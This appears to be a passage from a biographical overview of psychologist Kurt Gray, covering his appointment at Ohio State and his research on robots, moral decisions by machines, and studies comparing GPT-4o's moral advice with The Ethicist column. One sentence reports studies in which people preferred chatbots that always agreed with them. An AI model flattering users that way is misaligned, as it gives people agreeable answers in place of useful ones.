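Gray moved to Ohio State University in autumn 2025 as the first holder of the Weary Foundation Endowed Chair in the Social Psychology of Polarization and Misinformation. He also became the first faculty director of the Collaborative on the Science of Polarization and Misinformation, or C-SPAM, which brings together researchers from different fields. A $5 million gift from Gifford Weary, a psychologist and former dean at the university, and her family foundation supports both. The university announced the gift in 2023 and later chose Gray through a search committee.

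Most of C-SPAM's earlier research was about misinformation, including how well human and automated fact-checkers work. Gray's task is to expand its work on polarization, according to the university's announcement by Lauren Pond. He compared solving social problems one at a time to "whack-a-mole", because fixing one without understanding the whole system can create others.

The Center for the Science of Moral Understanding moved too. Ohio State University lists Gray as the centre's director, and the centre's home page now places it at Ohio State. Some online biographies are out of date. Penguin Random House's author page still listed him at UNC in July 2026, probably because *Outraged* came out several months before he left. Edge, a website for essays by scientists, lists him as an associate professor at UNC.

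### Honours

Gray's main awards are:

- **2013:** Rising Star, from the Association for Psychological Science, and the Theoretical Innovation Award of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, shared with Liane Young and Adam Waytz;
- **2014:** the Janet Taylor Spence Award for transformative early-career research, also from the Association for Psychological Science;
- **2016:** the Early Career Award of the International Social Cognition Network, which had given him and his collaborators its best paper award the year before;
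- **2017:** the Sage Young Scholar Award;
- **2025:** the Career Trajectory Award of the Society of Experimental Social Psychology (SESP).

The society gives the 2025 award to early- and mid-career researchers. Gray said it meant a lot to him because his work "often goes against the grain", according to Ohio State University's *Gray receives SESP Career Trajectory Award* (2025). He is the first Ohio State faculty member to win it since it began in 2006, but he had only just arrived, so it mostly recognises his work at UNC.

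## What has he found and said about artificial intelligence?

The Deepest Beliefs Lab tags 23 of its papers as about artificial intelligence. The older ones are mostly about how people react to robots and algorithms, and they rely on the distinction between agency and experience. Since 2023, Gray has also studied large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### Robots that seem to feel

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Mori proposed that people like robots more the more human they look, but that liking drops suddenly when robots look almost human. This drop is called the uncanny valley. In 2012, Gray and Wegner proposed that people are disturbed by the mind they see behind the robot's face, whereas a common explanation had been that the face itself is creepy. People expect machines to think but not to feel, and a robot that looks capable of love or fear violates that expectation.

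Gray described this work in a 2022 podcast interview, Sentience Institute's *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception*. He said that people get creeped out when researchers just tell them that a robot can feel, which a theory about faces can't explain. People find a human who lacks feelings, such as a psychopath, just as unnerving. Gray calls this the "experience gap" and doubts that any robot can cross it as long as people know it is a robot. But he also said that people would probably get used to robots with feelings, in which case the gap may only reflect what they are used to now. Brink, Gray and Wellman concluded in a 2019 paper that children acquire uncanny valley feelings as they grow up, which fits that reading.

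Kai Chi Yam, a frequent co-author, has studied these questions in the workplace. In one of their papers from 2022, workers were more spiteful to robot supervisors that seemed more human. In another, the rise of robots made workers feel less secure in their jobs and behave worse at work.

A study led by Joshua Jackson points to a more hopeful effect. White participants imagined being the treasurer of a post-apocalyptic community and divided pay among its members, who had jobs such as blacksmith or cook. When all the members were human, participants paid Black members less than white members for the same job. When some members were robots, the gap shrank a lot, according to Gray, who didn't remember the exact figures. He thinks robots make the differences between people look small. Participants didn't risk losing a job to a robot in this scenario, though, so Yam's findings are probably a better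 guide to real workplaces.

### Machines that make moral decisions

Yochanan Bigman, a postdoctoral researcher advised by Gray, wanted to know whether people would accept autonomous machines making life-and-death decisions. Endeavors' *Machine Morality* uses the example of a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian to introduce the problem.

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies. In the first six, people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel statistically explained part of the objection. This kind of analysis can't rule out the reverse, that people who already dislike the idea are more inclined to deny that machines have minds. In two of the six studies, people objected even when the machine's decision turned out well.

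Gray's favorite experiment from this project didn't really make it into the paper. Participants chose between a human doctor and an AI that would make recommendations about life and death. The AI cost nothing to run, so the hospital could afford more beds, and the researchers measured how many extra beds it took for participants to prefer the AI. Gray told the Sentience Institute interviewer that the break-even point was "something like 50 beds", more than some small hospitals have in total. A few people accepted the AI for one extra bed, and some refused it even for a thousand. He was quoting from memory and said he should check the data.

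People will choose an AI doctor that is much better than a terrible human one, but far fewer want the AI if both are right 90% of the time. Gray thinks this is because patients want a doctor who cares whether they live, and they don't believe a machine can. He thinks a convincing show of emotion would be enough in "99% of the cases", because people in a waiting room don't ask whether the feelings are real. That is hard to reconcile with the experience gap, since designers who add warmth to make a machine seem fit to decide risk making it creepy.

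The aversion also depends on what people fear from human decision-makers. Bigman, Yam, Gray and others reported in 2021 that the threat of racial and economic inequality makes people more willing to let an algorithm decide. Gray and his coauthors reported in 2022 that discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person.

### Can a language model replace human participants?

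Danica Dillion, then Gray's PhD student and now a postdoctoral researcher at Ohio State, extended this research to language models. In 2023, she, Gray and two colleagues published a paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on whether such models could replace the human participants in psychology studies. Models are attractive because they can answer thousands of questions quickly and cheaply, but their answers are only useful if they match what people would have said.

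Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, has since tested this for moral judgments. The university's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that his team had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared the average ratings with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The predictions correlated highly with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

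Both results can be true because a correlation mainly measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A model that exaggerated every human judgment by the same proportion would correlate perfectly with people and still get nearly every score wrong. The models erred partly in this way, tending to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

The models also gave many situations identical scores. One used 9 different values across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings had 57. This is partly because the averages of many people's ratings rarely coincide exactly. Still, a researcher using the models would have seen no difference between situations that people judged very differently. Neither model is recent, and newer ones may do better, but a high correlation alone wouldn't show that they do.

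### GPT-4o and the Ethicist

Gray's best-known AI paper, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), reports two studies of whether people think a model's moral advice is good. The Decoder describes both in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

In the first, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgments, some from other participants and some from GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. The raters found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its judgments slightly more often.

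The second study compared GPT-4o's advice with a harder standard, that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The team took 50 dilemmas from the column, had GPT-4o write its own advice, and asked 900 people to rate the advice from both sources. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

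The researchers call this kind of comparison a "Comparative Moral Turing Test". A machine passes if people rate its moral reasoning at least as highly as a human's, whereas the classic Turing test requires that people can't tell the machine from a human. GPT-4o passed the comparative test but failed the classic one, because participants could often tell which text came from a machine.

The preprint's title said that GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist, while the published title says that a model "rivals" one in "perceived" expertise. The published title is better because the ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers. They can't show whether the advice was right, since nobody has a set of correct answers to the questions in Appiah's column.

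Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes this objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. Someone who reads a dilemma quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the average of such reactions over Appiah's judgment. There is evidence that people can like things that don't serve them well. At a conference Gray co-organised in July 2026, the psychologist Steve Rathje presented studies in which people preferred chatbots that always agreed with them, according to Ohio State University's *Expert panel discusses how to make AI work* (2026).

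An earlier experiment shows the problem more directly. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, researchers asked ChatGPT in slightly different words whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, all of them well phrased. The researchers then showed each participant one of the answers, which influenced the participants' own judgments. Since the answers contradicted each other, at least some participants must have been following bad advice.

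### Style, memory and labels

Critics have also asked whether readers were responding to the writing. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, and the text analysis by Dillion and colleagues suggested that this could explain part of its advantage but not all of it. The objection has been made most fully about a different study. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults compare GPT-4's moral evaluations with ones written by undergraduates, and participants rated GPT-4's more highly. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) argues, as its title indicates, that style produced the difference. Appiah is a professional writer, so bad prose is a less likely explanation for Gray's result.

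A later test with Appiah's column dealt with style more directly. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers as a model for its writing. They also used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4 came out. This avoided a second problem in Gray's study, where GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns, along with Appiah's answers.

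With both changes, GPT-4's lead was small. People who rated one answer at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, and the results make it unlikely that Appiah was ahead by more than about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. People who saw both answers chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for members of the public, 51.3% for MBA students and 55.5% for a small panel of academics and clergy, but only 11 of the panel made this comparison, so their result could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that GPT-4's advice seemed about as useful as Appiah's, even to readers with some training, but weaker evidence that it seemed better.

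None of these readers knew which answer came from a machine. To see what difference that makes, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups:

- The first group saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6% of their choices were for a human adviser.
- The second group saw both answers with the sources labelled, and 53.2% of their choices were for the human's.
- The third group saw both answers without labels, and the figure fell to 46.3%.

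These results help reconcile Gray's two best-known findings about AI. In 2018, people disliked the idea of a machine making moral decisions, but in 2025, they liked moral advice that came from one. In Meincke's experiment, most of the resistance disappeared once people could read the advice, although the label still lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points. Asking for advice is also different from handing over the decision, and none of these participants had to live with the result.

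Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar prejudice without labelling answers as human or machine. Their participants read justifications that people or older OpenAI models had written for choices in moral dilemmas, and guessed the source. They were right 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the machine's answers than with the human ones. Yet they agreed less with any answer they believed came from a machine. Typos, length and the use of "I" affected their guesses about the source but had no direct link to agreement. Style may therefore affect agreement partly because readers use it to guess the source.

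### What Gray has said in public

Gray gave the Sentience Institute interview on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said that algorithms used for decisions such as parole are biased because people train them on biased information, but that they have "a lot of promise" and society shouldn't scrap them. He thought it was "a little premature" to change the law to give AI rights. He didn't believe that the language and image generators of the time could feel anything, and he worried that concern for machines might come at the expense of people. If he had to choose between an AI companion and a family with malaria, he would choose the family. But he thought robots would deserve moral rights if they ever convinced him that they were fully human.

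Gray has since co-written a newsletter essay with a much bolder title, *AI is More Moral than You* (Gray, Pratt and Devine, 2025). It came out on 11 February 2025, the same month as the study of Appiah's column. Taken literally, the title goes well beyond that study, which measured how people rated advice, not how anyone behaves. The title also fits badly with how Gray describes his job. In his March 2026 podcast interview with Ohio State University, he said that he studies how people make moral judgments and leaves what morality ought to be to philosophers, theologians and pastors.

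Gray's most academic statement on AI is "The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in the 2025 edition of *The Handbook of Social Psychology*, written with Yam, Dillion, Adam Waytz and another colleague. He was already working on it when he gave the 2022 interview. He said it had made him think about what sets robots and AI apart, which is that people create them to replace other agents, such as workers or even spouses.

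In July 2026, Gray, Dillion and Helen Devine, his lab manager, held the Mind and Machine Alignment Summit in Columbus. More than 80 people registered for three days of talks on aligning AI with human values, with speakers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Ohio State University's *Ohio State to host innovative summit on AI and human values* (2026). Dillion called alignment "one of the most important problems of our age". In his published remarks, Gray talked about the university, saying the summit would lead to lasting collaborations and put Ohio "at the center of the conversation". He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it.

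### Dyadic morality as equations

Others have been more willing to draw policy from his work. In *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, turns Gray's theory into equations that an AI system could use. He says the paper neither defends the theory against its rivals nor tests it.

The starting point is that perceived wrongness depends on three quantities multiplied together:

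wrongness ∝ intentionality of the agent × vulnerability of the patient × causality of the harm

If any factor is zero, so is the wrongness, which is why people don't think it's immoral to smash a rock. Varshney describes the multiplication as a placeholder. In the fuller, causal model, the patient's vulnerability and the harm together produce suffering, which combines with intention to produce wrongness.

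Varshney then adds rules for how human judgment departs from ordinary causal reasoning. One is Gray's idea of dyadic completion. Another is that people see a side effect as more intentional when it is bad. If a chief executive cares only about profit and a programme happens to harm the environment, people say the harm was intentional, but if the programme happens to help, they say the help was unintentional.

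The rule for moral typecasting is less convincing. It makes agency inversely proportional to vulnerability, so doubling one halves the other. The effect in Gray and Wegner's restaurant experiment was much weaker than that, and the 2007 survey found no such trade-off for adults. Taken literally, the equation also implies that a rock, which has no vulnerability, has unlimited agency.

The policy advice starts from the claim that AI is the "ultimate villain", because people see it as able to act but not to suffer. Varshney recommends that:

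- developers name one identifiable person who is accountable, since blame shared among many people shrinks to almost nothing for each;
- safety rules specify whom the AI must protect, instead of listing forbidden topics, because no list can anticipate every harm;
- an AI that refuses a request explain whom the refusal protects;
- companies respond to failures by acknowledging the harm and explaining the system's limits, so that people don't see an evil intention behind it.

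The "villain" claim fits poorly with the finding by Bigman, Gray and others that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person. Following the advice about failures could make people less angry without making the system any safer.

Protecting the vulnerable also requires deciding who is vulnerable, and on Gray's theory people disagree about that. Varshney proposes measuring each community's perceptions separately, because a worldwide average might not describe anyone. Language models could supply the ratings from a description of the community, although Varshney warns that they lean towards Western views. Grizzard's results suggest a further problem. The equations need both the order and the strength of people's moral judgments, and the models in that study got the order roughly right but often missed the strength.
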